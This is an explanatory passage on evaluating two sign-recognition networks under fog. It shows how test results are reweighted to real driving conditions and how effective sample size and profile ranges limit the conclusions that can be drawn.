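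Suppose an evaluator tests two sign-recognition networks on 1,000 foggy versions of photographs, 250 in each of four visibility bands. Weather records give the share of driving hours in each band.

| | Clear | Light fog | Moderate fog | Thick fog | Equal weights | Whole year | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the year | 80% | 14% | 5% | 1% | | | |
| Share of winter | 50% | 25% | 17% | 8% | | | |
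| Network A, accuracy | 98% | 92% | 75% | 40% | 76.3% | 95.4% | 88.0% |
| Network B, accuracy | 96% | 93% | 85% | 60% | 83.5% | 94.7% | 90.5% |

The last two columns show the reweighted test results. Each band's weight is its share in use divided by its share of the test. For the whole year, the weights are 3.2 for clear weather, 0.56 for light fog, 0.2 for moderate fog and 0.04 for thick fog.

Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, because a few results count for most of it. The effective sample size measures this loss:

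effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The 1,000 test images are worth about 378 images (1,000² / 2,649) drawn at the frequencies of the whole year. This gives network A's score a margin of error of roughly 2 percentage points, so its 0.7-point lead over network B is too small to distinguish the two.

Reweighting works less well in the opposite direction. If the evaluator had drawn the 1,000 images at the whole year's frequencies and then reweighted them to give every band equal importance, the effective sample size would have been 125. The effective sample size also doesn't show whether any conditions are missing altogether. If the test had included no thick fog, it could still be high, even though the score would exclude the most dangerous hours of the winter.

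Operational profiles are uncertain, and they change with the season and the place. The evaluator can calculate the score under every plausible profile and report the range, which takes almost no extra work and is less pessimistic than searching for the least favorable distribution. Between the whole-year and winter profiles, network A ranges from 88.0% to 95.4% and network B from 90.5% to 94.7%. Network B looks safer for cars that drive mostly in foggy valleys, but the evaluator should test more images with moderate and thick fog before relying on a lead of 2.5 points.
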